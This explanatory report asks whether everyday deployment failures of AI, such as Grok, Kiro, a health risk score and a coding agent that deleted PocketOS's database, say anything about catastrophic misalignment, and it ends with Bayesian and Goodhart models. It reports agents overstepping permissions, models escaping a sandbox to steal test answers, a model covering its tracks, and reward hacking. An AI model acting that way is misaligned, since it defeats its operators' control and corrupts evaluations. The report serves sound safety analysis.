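# What failures of deployed AI show about aligning advanced AI

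## What deployment failures are and what is disputed

Companies and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, write software, rank patients and explain regulations, and some of these uses do harm. People who investigate a failure sometimes put most of the blame on something other than the AI itself, such as an instruction that an operator added or a target that a manager chose because it was easy to measure. AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and its most serious concerns are about systems far more capable than today's. People disagree about whether alignment researchers can learn anything from everyday failures.

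In this report, the *model* is the trained network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research aims, defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs. It reserves "AI system" for one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. A model's *setting* is everything around it when it is in use: instructions, tools, permissions, monitoring, users, and business targets. The *developer* trains the model and the *deployer* puts it to use. One company may do both, and laws differ in how they separate the two roles.

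A *context-driven deployment failure* is a harm that whoever examined it judged to come mainly from how people configured, placed, connected or rewarded an AI system, rather than from what training led the model to pursue. This takes judgement because a harm can have both kinds of cause. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University treats harms as produced jointly by a system's human, material, technical and social components. Chen and Metcalf (2024) observe in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that an AI system can function perfectly and still fail at the point of use. They describe Sepsis Watch, a Duke University Hospital program that helps staff spot sepsis. Its designers had modelled the physicians' expertise but overlooked the nurses and technicians who would do most of the work of interpreting its output. The program succeeded partly because those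 staff rebuilt their routines around it.

Four cases give an idea of the range:

- In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, produced antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler after an update fed it discarded instructions, as xAI explained in an apology that Engadget printed in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).
- In December 2025 an Amazon engineer used the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, with broader permissions than the company expected, and one of Amazon's cloud services went down, an event that Engadget covered in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.
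- A risk score that health systems used to find patients in need of extra care predicted what each patient would cost instead of how ill each patient was, and Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.
- New York City's official chatbot for business owners gave answers that would have led them to break the law, for example by taking a cut of their employees' tips, as The Markup recounts in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

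### The ideas behind the dispute

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls an AI system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. In the extreme failure, *catastrophic misalignment*, a very capable AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and does harm too large for anyone to undo. The usual explanation of how this could happen is that developers adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it. Quite different aims can score equally well in training but lead to different behaviour in new situations. A capable system with the wrong aim might also hide it, because people would intervene if they noticed.

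The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, describes the outcome as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists the abilities this would require, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Experts disagree greatly about how likely this is, and all the evidence is indirect because nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

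A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, such as time spent in an app for benefit to the user. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking what is wanted once people optimise it hard. A score can be thought of as true benefit plus everything else that raises it. Under light optimisation, high scores may come mostly from high benefit. As people optimise harder, they start to find options where the "everything else" is large, because those are often easier to find, and benefit can stall or fall while the score climbs. In *reward hacking*, a closely related problem, an AI earns a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. The health score is a simpler case, because its proxy, cost, understated the illness of Black patients from the start, without anyone optimising it. Unequal access to care meant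 that less money was spent on treating them.

*Iterative correction* means making a system safe by releasing it, noticing failures and fixing them. xAI repaired Grok this way. The faulty update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Staff then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and the company removed the old code and published the new instructions. The method depends on failures that people can see and survive, and on somebody having both the power and a reason to fix them.

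*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate handovers to AI, without a takeover. A firm might let an AI system handle its purchasing, and a ministry might let one decide benefit claims. Each handover could be sensible on its own, yet together they could leave people with little say. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related logical point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone could be enough.

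### What the two sides claim

One side holds that deployment failures are product and governance problems with familiar remedies, such as tighter access rules, testing before launch and legal liability. Amazon, an interested party, took this view of the outage involving Kiro. It blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. On this view, catastrophic misalignment is about what a model would pursue even in a well-run setting, so a badly set permission has no bearing on it.

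Policy writing often draws a similar boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes present-day outputs that conflict with people's intentions from its loss-of-control scenarios. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), grades misalignment by seriousness. Ordinary errors, such as made-up facts, are the mildest. Strategic behaviour, such as exploiting a loophole or concealing information, is worse, and a lasting aim incompatible with human control is worst. According to the primer, no study has demonstrated such an aim in a deployed frontier model.

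The other side accepts much of this diagnosis and draws three lessons from it. The first is that deployers optimise proxies, and that a more capable model will optimise them harder. A company that depends on attention has reason to ask for engagement, and a model that faithfully follows its wishes will supply it whether or not users are better off. Better alignment with the deployer does not help here and could make matters worse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly notes that alignment with the developer may reduce control from the users' perspective. Grok is a small example. One of the three instructions that xAI blamed was to keep replies engaging, and the company concluded that the instructions had steered the bot to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. This is xAI's account of its own product, and it does not separate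 the effect of the engagement instruction from that of the other two.

The second lesson is that influence passes to AI through decisions people make for convenience. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it takes any action, but the engineer's role carried wider permissions than anyone had planned. The argument is that many such arrangements across an economy would lead to something like gradual disempowerment. The example is weak support for such a large claim, because Amazon could take the permissions back and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The lesson also assumes that handovers become hard to reverse, which an outage of this sort does not show.

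The third lesson is that correction depends on incentives, and New York's chatbot is the better example of this. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*, an Associated Press article from April 2024, that the city was leaving the bot online although its errors were public. Then-mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. It took the bot down only in early 2026, twenty-two months after that report, when a new mayor facing a $12 billion budget gap named it as a possible saving. If a city can leave an embarrassing fault for so long, a company might leave a profitable one for longer. But perhaps the city made little effort because little was at stake, and a dangerous fault would have brought a much quicker response.

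### Evidence about AI systems, deployers and institutions

A deployment failure may be evidence about the AI system, the people who deployed it, or the institutions that responded. Much of the disagreement comes from mistaking evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

Grok shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failure came from the AI system or its operator. xAI said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. Yet on 12 July Musk wrote, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through its instructions, and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*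 (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to both causes: developers first train such models on unfiltered online data, and the changes to Grok then seemed to have encouraged toxic output. xAI's experiments, in which the behaviour stopped when a line was removed from the instructions, show that the line mattered for this model, but not whether a different model with the same instructions would have praised Hitler.

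A second coding failure resembles Kiro's but differs in a way that matters for alignment. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software serves car-rental businesses. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without approval of each step.) OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. Instead of stopping to ask, it searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to the task, and used the token to delete a storage volume. The setting made the token available and gave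 it broad permissions, but the agent's search for it is at least partly attributable to the model. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage without changing that behaviour.

The health score is mostly evidence about human choices, because the algorithm predicted costs, as its designers had asked. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?), and a cost predictor can pass verification but fail validation. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that designers of such tools often choose future spending as the target, which suggests a common industry practice more than a mistake by one firm. The direct evidence is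 narrower, since the original study examined a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

Evidence about deployers may also stay relevant longer than evidence about models. A new model can make last year's observations of model behaviour obsolete in months, whereas managers' reasons for picking a convenient metric or skipping a review change slowly. Evidence about deployers also bears fairly directly on catastrophic risk, because safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control, and deployers have to get those measures right. The measures that CSIS recommends include limits on tool permissions and human approval for consequential actions. Whether such measures could ever suffice for a highly capable system is disputed, so a good record with permissions today would be only partly reassuring.

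How well an institution responds to a failure is also a separate question from how serious the fault was. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a chatbot that had wrongly suggested to a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate and awarded the customer $650.88, as the legal news site Mondaq reports. In that case an outside body could order redress, whereas in New York it was up to the government that ran the bot to withdraw it.

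### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments can show what follows from a set of premises and reveal unstated ones, but not whether the premises are true. Formal models do the same with more precision. Researchers can use a model to prove that optimising a poor measure eventually does harm under given assumptions, but they need observation to find out how many real deployers meet those assumptions.

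Experiments are the best way to find causes, because a researcher can change the instructions and hold the model fixed, or the reverse. But their conditions are artificial. The known cases of AI models attempting blackmail or hiding their abilities come mostly from deliberate stress tests, and CSIS warns against reading them as descriptions of ordinary use. Records of everyday use show what people do with AI and how often, but they rarely show what happened to those people afterwards or what would have happened without the AI.

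An incident report shows that something can happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the days without incidents. Its details may also be unreliable. The OECD's summary of the PocketOS deletion is labelled "AI generated", and the news report in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday 25 April 2026, although that day was a Saturday.

Audits test a system directly, and repeating one can show whether a known fault remains. But an audit covers only what the auditor thought to test, on the day of the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot and considers the science too young for them to certify a system as safe. Unlike a single audit, a case history follows a problem over years and can reveal who pressed for a repair and why. But historians often choose dramatic cases, and an older industry may be less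 like AI than it seems.

Surveys measure whom people blame, which is a poor guide to who was at fault. Policy documents record what governments and companies have committed to do, which may differ from what they actually do. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI promised additional checks, saying that someone had bypassed its review process for changes to the bot's instructions (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). Less than two months later, xAI released the update that set off the Hitler posts.

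## Arguments that these failures differ in kind from catastrophic misalignment

The view that everyday failures have no bearing on catastrophe rests partly on how alignment is defined. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition covers the AI's aims but not its competence, so an aligned system can still misunderstand a request or carry it out badly. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, uses nearly the same definition but applies it to what the system's designers want. He also distinguishes alignment from control. A person may do what another wants because they share a goal or because the other has power over them, and an AI system might likewise behave well only because something restrains it.

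By this definition, a loose permission or a badly chosen target is a person's mistake rather than the system's. People who think deployment failures differ in kind from catastrophic misalignment can add five contrasts, some much stronger than others. First, in a deployment failure, nothing in the system works against the people trying to correct it. Second, changing the setting removes the fault. Third, the harm is visible and people survive it. Fourth, the system often fails because it isn't capable enough, whereas a catastrophe would require great competence. Fifth, people learn to fix these faults in AI that can't overpower them, and what they learn may be no use once AI can.

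### Whether anything resists correction

Dung writes that aeroplanes and bombs cause harm through accidents or misuse. Accidents are usually limited in time and place, and misuse requires people. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI could keep working against human interests and try to thwart containment. The usual reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and it will not pursue its original goal if that goal is changed, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent both.

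Nothing of this sort happened with Grok. xAI deleted some instructions and the behaviour stopped. Agents are a harder case, because they work around obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, is somewhat reassured that the system was following instructions and had set itself no high-level goal, although he expects more such incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents also kept running on OpenAI's own computers and never copied themselves elsewhere.

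Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that "only doing what it was told" is how people always expected misalignment to work. In the best-known thought experiment, somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the whole world into paperclips. The AI needs no wish to rebel, because people who try to stop it are obstacles to its task. Alexander argues that training on coding, hacking and games gives models similar goals of completing tasks. He accepts a distinction, which he credits to the policy writer Samuel Hammond, between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and he counts the July intrusion as misbehavior. But he describes a test at Anthropic in which a model came across an answer key, and a tool for reading its internal activity showed it working out how to cover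 its tracks. That is a small step towards resisting correction, though it happened in a test and not in ordinary use.

Another reply is that the deployer may resist correcting a harmful feature that earns it money. This is a real obstacle, but courts, regulators and voters can overrule a company, and its reluctance is no evidence that a model would resist correction. The contrast therefore holds for most deployment failures. It is weakest for agents, because the same drive to finish a task could lead a more capable system to resist correction.

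### Whether changing the setting removes the fault

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the July intrusion more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Many people would say the same of the Kiro and Grok failures, since the operators fixed them without retraining.

Dung draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fact, taking a fault that disappears with a new prompt as a sign that the model is misaligned. The language model GPT-3 did better at mathematics when users told it to think step by step. Dung infers that it had the ability all along and had not been trying to do what its designers wanted.

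Which reading is right depends on what the change to the prompt did. If a user asks for a correct answer but gets one only after adjusting the prompt, the model had an ability that it was not reliably using for the user's purpose. If bad behaviour stops when an operator deletes an instruction that asked for it, the model was following instructions. Grok falls between the two, because xAI blamed, among other things, an instruction to keep replies engaging, which did not ask for praise of Hitler.

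Dung distinguishes alignment from control. Taking away a permission is a form of control, and the system may behave well afterwards, but whatever led it to misuse the permission is still there. PocketOS's coding agent, for instance, would presumably still have gone looking for a token. Control may be enough for a weak system, but it becomes less dependable when the system is good at defeating controls, as OpenAI's models were in July. Alexander allows that a perfectly built test environment would presumably have contained them, but it is unrealistic to expect every deployer to build one.

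Faults in the setting can also change the model itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes David Spies, who examined the hacking test. The test required models to exploit a particular weakness, but its tasks had other solutions that the designers had not intended. Instead of removing these, the designers had a language model judge afterwards whether each solution was the intended one. A model that found two routes could not tell which would count, so stealing the answers was a surer way to get a good score. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, comments that this does little harm in a test, but he worries that developers train models on tasks with the same flaw, so that the models learn that honest work fails and cheating works. Fixing the task afterwards would not necessarily remove the habit.

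Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, rejects the argument that the July intrusion shows current alignment methods do not work. He suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. Alexander notes that this was a guess, because OpenAI had said only that it was running the models without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. He would judge a system against a target fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what somebody could have known at the time. Otherwise people could call almost any bad result "unintended" after the event. Under this rule, alignment researchers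 cannot count every deployment failure as evidence for their view, and a company cannot offer a year without accidents as proof that its model is aligned.

### Whether the harm is visible and survivable

Grok's posts were public, and a company soon notices when its database is gone. The bias in the health risk score was much harder to see, and it took researchers to find it.

Dung gives an example of how a fault can look harmless. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found that it could score more by circling in one place, repeatedly crashing into another boat and a wall, than by racing. Anybody watching could see the problem. But Dung suggests that if the targets had been elsewhere, the highest-scoring route might have included finishing the race slowly,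 and observers might have put the result down to lack of skill. Harm from a badly chosen business target could easily be overlooked in a similar way, because a service that was slightly worse for its users than it should be would not attract much attention.

People do survive these failures, but this is partly a selection effect, because a disaster that ended human control would never appear in a catalogue of incidents. The damage a fault does also depends on what the system is connected to. An excessive permission that could interrupt a cloud service for a few hours could do much more harm in a hospital or a power company. A run of survivable failures may therefore show mainly that deployers have not yet given AI systems much access to critical systems.

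### Whether the failures come from weakness

The New York and Air Canada chatbots got the rules wrong. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, whereas an AI that caused a catastrophe would be extremely good at what it was doing. Dung partly agrees, because some misbehaviour arises when a model generalises badly from the human ratings it received in training, and a more capable model might generalise better.

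Dung also suggests telling weakness from misalignment by checking whether the desired behaviour was easier than what the system did, and whether less capable systems behave better. The CoastRunners agent looks misaligned on both counts. Racing round the course is simpler than finding the loop, and a less skilled agent might never have found the loop and would have raced. The chatbots seem weak rather than misaligned, because correct legal advice is harder to produce than fluent wrong advice, and nobody would expect a worse chatbot to give better advice. Dung does class ChatGPT's confident falsehoods as misalignment, which stretches the term, and he admits in a footnote that alignment and capability cannot always be separated cleanly.

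The failure of PocketOS's agent is more like the racing boat's, because a less able agent would probably have stopped at the first error. Competence hardly mattered to the risk score's failure, since even a perfect predictor of cost would have had the same bias. So limited ability explains the chatbots' failures fairly well, but not the agent's or the risk score's.

### Dung's argument from current misalignment

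Dung argues by induction from two systems he considers misaligned, ChatGPT as it was in January 2023 and the CoastRunners agent. He says they suggest five features that misalignment tends to have. He then considers what those features would mean for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is better than people in some strategically important fields and competent in many others. Dung does not discuss deployment failures as such, but his argument might extend to them if they share these features.

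| Feature of misalignment | Dung's evidence | Deployment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect | OpenAI did not expect its agent to exploit the score; casual users could miss ChatGPT's falsehoods | Often shared: Amazon had not expected Kiro to have such broad permissions, and the risk score's bias was hard to see |
| Hard to remedy | OpenAI trained ChatGPT against falsehoods and offensive speech, and both persisted | Mostly not shared: an operator can often delete an instruction or narrow a permission quickly |
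| Independent of the training method | Text prediction, human ratings and game rewards all led to it | Shared: a cost predictor and a chatbot can both fail because somebody chose a poor target |
| Makes a system less useful | ChatGPT's falsehoods limited its commercial uses | Sometimes reversed: an engagement target can pay the deployer while it harms users |
| The default result of machine learning | Designers often need many rounds of trial and error | Unknown: nobody counts the deployments that go well |

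The second row supports the view that these failures differ in kind from catastrophic misalignment. Dung worries that even developers who try hard cannot give an AI the right goals, and the deployment cases offer little evidence of a technical difficulty that serious.

Dung counts the link between alignment and usefulness as a reason for optimism, because it gives companies an incentive not to release misaligned AI. That incentive disappears when the people who profit from a system are not the people it harms. Dung touches on this in a footnote about social media recommendation systems, which may maximise clicks or viewing time at the expense of users' wellbeing. He doubts whether this would count as misalignment if the designers wanted the clicks.

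His induction rests on two cases, and he acknowledges that they are not exhaustive and that others might show different features. He also defines a goal loosely, so that a system has one if describing it that way helps to predict or understand what it does. A boat going round in circles has a goal in this sense, but having one does not imply any ability to plan against people. The part of his conclusion in which an AGI resists shutdown or pretends to be aligned until it can take power comes from instrumental convergence, not from the two cases. Deployment failures cannot support that part either.

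### Before and after AI can overpower people

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth reasons that people will probably survive if iterative correction works, so anyone trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on the ways it could fail. It could fail if an AI's abilities jumped suddenly or if an AI hid its faults. It could also fail if people didn't notice a problem or never thought to look for it, both of which already happen with deployed AI.

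In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguish more sharply between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that is strong enough to do so. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on the weaker AI, but the methods have to work on the stronger AI the first time. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can examine freely on the ground but cannot reach after launch. Dung agrees that the threat of disempowerment would rule out trial and error.

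If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, xAI's repair of Grok gives no reassurance about a system that could prevent its own repair. But their argument weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. An institution that handles an easy problem may still fail at a hard one, while one that can't handle the easy problem will probably fail at the hard one too. So someone can accept everything they say about the gap and still learn from today's failures of correction. This inference assumes that the institution was trying, and it is not clear how hard New York City tried to correct its chatbot.

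The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that the gap may not be so sharp. AI might become dangerous gradually, with several serious but recoverable incidents on the way. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), called the July intrusion "error-correcting" because people detected, contained and disclosed it. Alexander also expects early incidents to give people a few extra chances, but he doubts that this would continue with a superintelligent AI, which would know that warnings alarm people and would try not to give any. How sharp the gap is depends on how quickly abilities grow and whether AI systems conceal them, and failures caused by a bad instruction or overly broad permissions reveal little about either.

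### Safety as something outside the model

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, reject the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that the question is what goes on inside a model. Their main example is a phishing email, whose text can be identical to that of an honest message. The sender's purpose or the link inside makes it a fraud, so a model asked only to write the text lacks the information to distinguish the two. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email filters. If safety depends this much on context, people should handle most of the risk at deployment, and the failures in this report are central to AI safety whatever they show about alignment.

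In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared real incidents with the technical safety problems listed in an influential 2016 paper, such as reward hacking, harmful side effects and behaviour that goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions. They found that the list's vocabulary described a range of what had gone wrong, but that a fuller explanation also had to include the people and organisations around the system. This counts against a clean division between technical safety and deployment, but it does not show that the same mechanism is at work in both, because two failures can share a name and have different causes.

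Großmann goes further and denies that anyone can verify alignment as a property of a model. People's intentions conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, so there is no single fixed target. Even with a fixed target, verification has mathematical limits. For networks in which signals pass in one direction only, checking an alignment property across every possible input is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. For systems as flexible as a general-purpose computer, it is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. No finite number of tests can verify alignment for an unlimited range of inputs. And a group of individually aligned systems may still do harm together. Großmann objects to MIRI's demand that AI development stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem, because he does not think the problem can be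 solved permanently.

The mathematical results prove less than the paper's title suggests. They concern the worst case, as Großmann says, and similar limits apply to ordinary software, where engineers still verify particular programs. The results rule out a general certificate that any model is safe in any circumstances. It may still be possible to show that one system is safe for a restricted job, with the restrictions set by its deployer.

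The phishing example extends less clearly to agents. A model that writes one email sees almost nothing of its surroundings, whereas an agent can investigate and change them. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the July intrusion, and Großmann quotes one agent's remark that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue. That agent had the relevant context and carried on, so the model's inclinations mattered as well as the defences around it.

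People also disagree about this because the diagnosis affects the remedy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, says the real lesson of the July breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. But a regulator who treated every such event as a configuration error might make the opposite mistake and never examine the model.

### How much an observation should change anyone's mind

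Bayes' rule can keep these questions separate. It updates a belief by multiplying the odds in its favour by how likely the observation would be if the belief were true, divided by how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Misconfigured permissions cause outages in all kinds of software, so the probability of seeing such an outage might be 0.9 whether advanced AI is hard or easy to align. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the outage would not be evidence about the difficulty of alignment, however dramatic it was.

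Suppose a public body leaves a faulty chatbot online long after journalists have exposed its faults. Suppose also that the probability of this is 0.6 if institutions generally respond badly to AI failures and 0.2 if they generally respond well. The chatbot case is then three times as likely if institutions respond badly, so someone who began with even odds should now think it 75% likely that they do.

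This second observation is not evidence about alignment, but it can still raise the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if alignment is hard and institutions also respond badly, and that these are independent and each 50% likely. The risk is then 25%. If the news about the chatbot raises the probability that institutions respond badly to 75%, the risk rises to 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%.

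The result depends heavily on the 0.2 probability assumed under good institutions. Perhaps even good institutions neglect chatbots, because chatbots matter little. If the probability is 0.5 instead, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the new probability is only about 55%. Two cases like New York's would raise even odds to 9 to 1 if they were independent and nobody had picked them for their outcome. But a neglected fault makes a better news story than one that is quickly repaired, so the cases that reach the public should probably get a smaller ratio.

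The same method helps with a dispute about whether a mild first incident is reassuring. After the July intrusion, the economist Tyler Cowen listed three ways it might change how worried people should be, in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). One reason to worry more was that the event came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected. The two reasons to worry less were that Chinese AI seemed to have performed well in defence and that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He thought the net effect was indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the reassuring parts.

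Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's round-up of the debate that the Chinese model had not defended anything, because Hugging Face used it to analyse an attack that had already succeeded. He objected more strongly to taking comfort from the lack of harm. He argued that a mild cough is not good news when it is the first symptom of cancer, because it shows that the danger is real and people already know from other cases how bad it can get. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, likewise calls it "exactly the wrong reaction" to relax because nothing truly bad has happened yet.

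Alexander is right about a single incident. The first incident has a 95% chance of being mild if 5% of such incidents do serious harm, and a 100% chance if none do. After a mild first incident, someone who began at 50% for the more dangerous hypothesis should update in the direction Cowen suggests, but only to about 49%.

The effect would grow with repetition. Twenty mild incidents in a row would have a probability of about 0.36 under the more dangerous hypothesis, and the same person would end up giving that hypothesis a probability of about 26%. This calculation assumes that the twentieth incident is as dangerous as the first, which is doubtful when the models keep improving. Alexander's analogies also have a weakness, because doctors know from many earlier patients how cancer progresses, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AI. He relies instead on the harm that human hackers can do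 and the steady improvement of AI. These make a serious AI hacking incident plausible, but they give less support to the idea that an AI could take control and keep it.

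## Formal models of a deployer optimising a poor measure

A company that runs an AI product can change much about it without retraining the model, including its instructions, its tone and how often it prompts users to come back. If the company tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best on some metric, it has optimised the product for that metric, even though the model itself is unchanged. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats training, choosing among outputs and rewriting prompts as three ways to get the same result, since each shifts what a system produces towards whatever scores well. This shift can happen even if nobody knows what is wrong with the score.

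Wahi cites their own earlier work on a working product, where changing a prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. This example shows an empty improvement rather than a harmful one. Mathematical models help explain when optimising a poor measure only wastes effort and when it leaves people worse off.

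### Four ways a metric can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the *regressional* variant, selecting the highest score also selects for measurement error that raised it. Singh, Nan and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) using the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They entered the same model under two names, and the entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the gap was probably noise, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still gain from it. Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

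The *extremal* variant occurs when a metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, short conversations with a customer-service bot might usually mean that it solved the problem, but a deployer who picks the configuration with the shortest conversations may end up with a bot that makes customers give up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant especially scary because it may not appear under weak optimisation.

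In the *causal* variant, the deployer intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. People who like an app tend to open it every day, so a company might send daily reminders. The reminders get people to open the app more often but don't make them like it more. Wahi's prompt is similar because the new wording changed the judge's verdict without improving the work.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. A hospital might buy whichever model tops a leaderboard, and developers who expect this will tune their models for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such tuning by raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

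The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because the regressional variant can be quite harmless.

### When the error is independent of the value

Suppose the metric measures each configuration's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The metric's scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning configuration scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Because value and error contribute equally to the spread, the winner's true value is on average half its score, or about 1.8.

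The deployer gets half the value the metric indicated, but this is still much better than the average of 0 from a random choice. A deployer who could see true value directly would do only somewhat better, at 2.5. The chance that the winner is worse than an average configuration is 1 in 101. *Embedded Agency* says the way to beat this form of Goodhart's law is to "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score to estimate true value. Halving doesn't change which configuration wins, so the deployer would make the same choice with more realistic expectations.

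The conclusion depends on the error having light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising, as long as true value has no upper limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than true value, the average eventually falls back to what a random choice would give.

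For example, suppose the true value is normal but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A bar of 20 then lets through about one configuration in 8,000. A configuration worth 2 needs an error above 18 to pass and one worth 0 needs an error above 20, so the better one is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. The accepted configurations have an average true value of about 0.15, which drops to 0.03 if the bar rises to 100. If the error is normal instead, a bar of 5 is roughly as selective as the bar of 20 was, but the configuration worth 2 is about 4,700 times as likely to pass as the one worth 0, and the accepted configurations have an average true value of about 2.7.

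*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed error can also make further selection harmful. If true value has an upper limit, it first rises as selection becomes stricter and then falls sharply. The paper's rough rule is that selecting less than the top 49% could be counterproductive, even when the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9.

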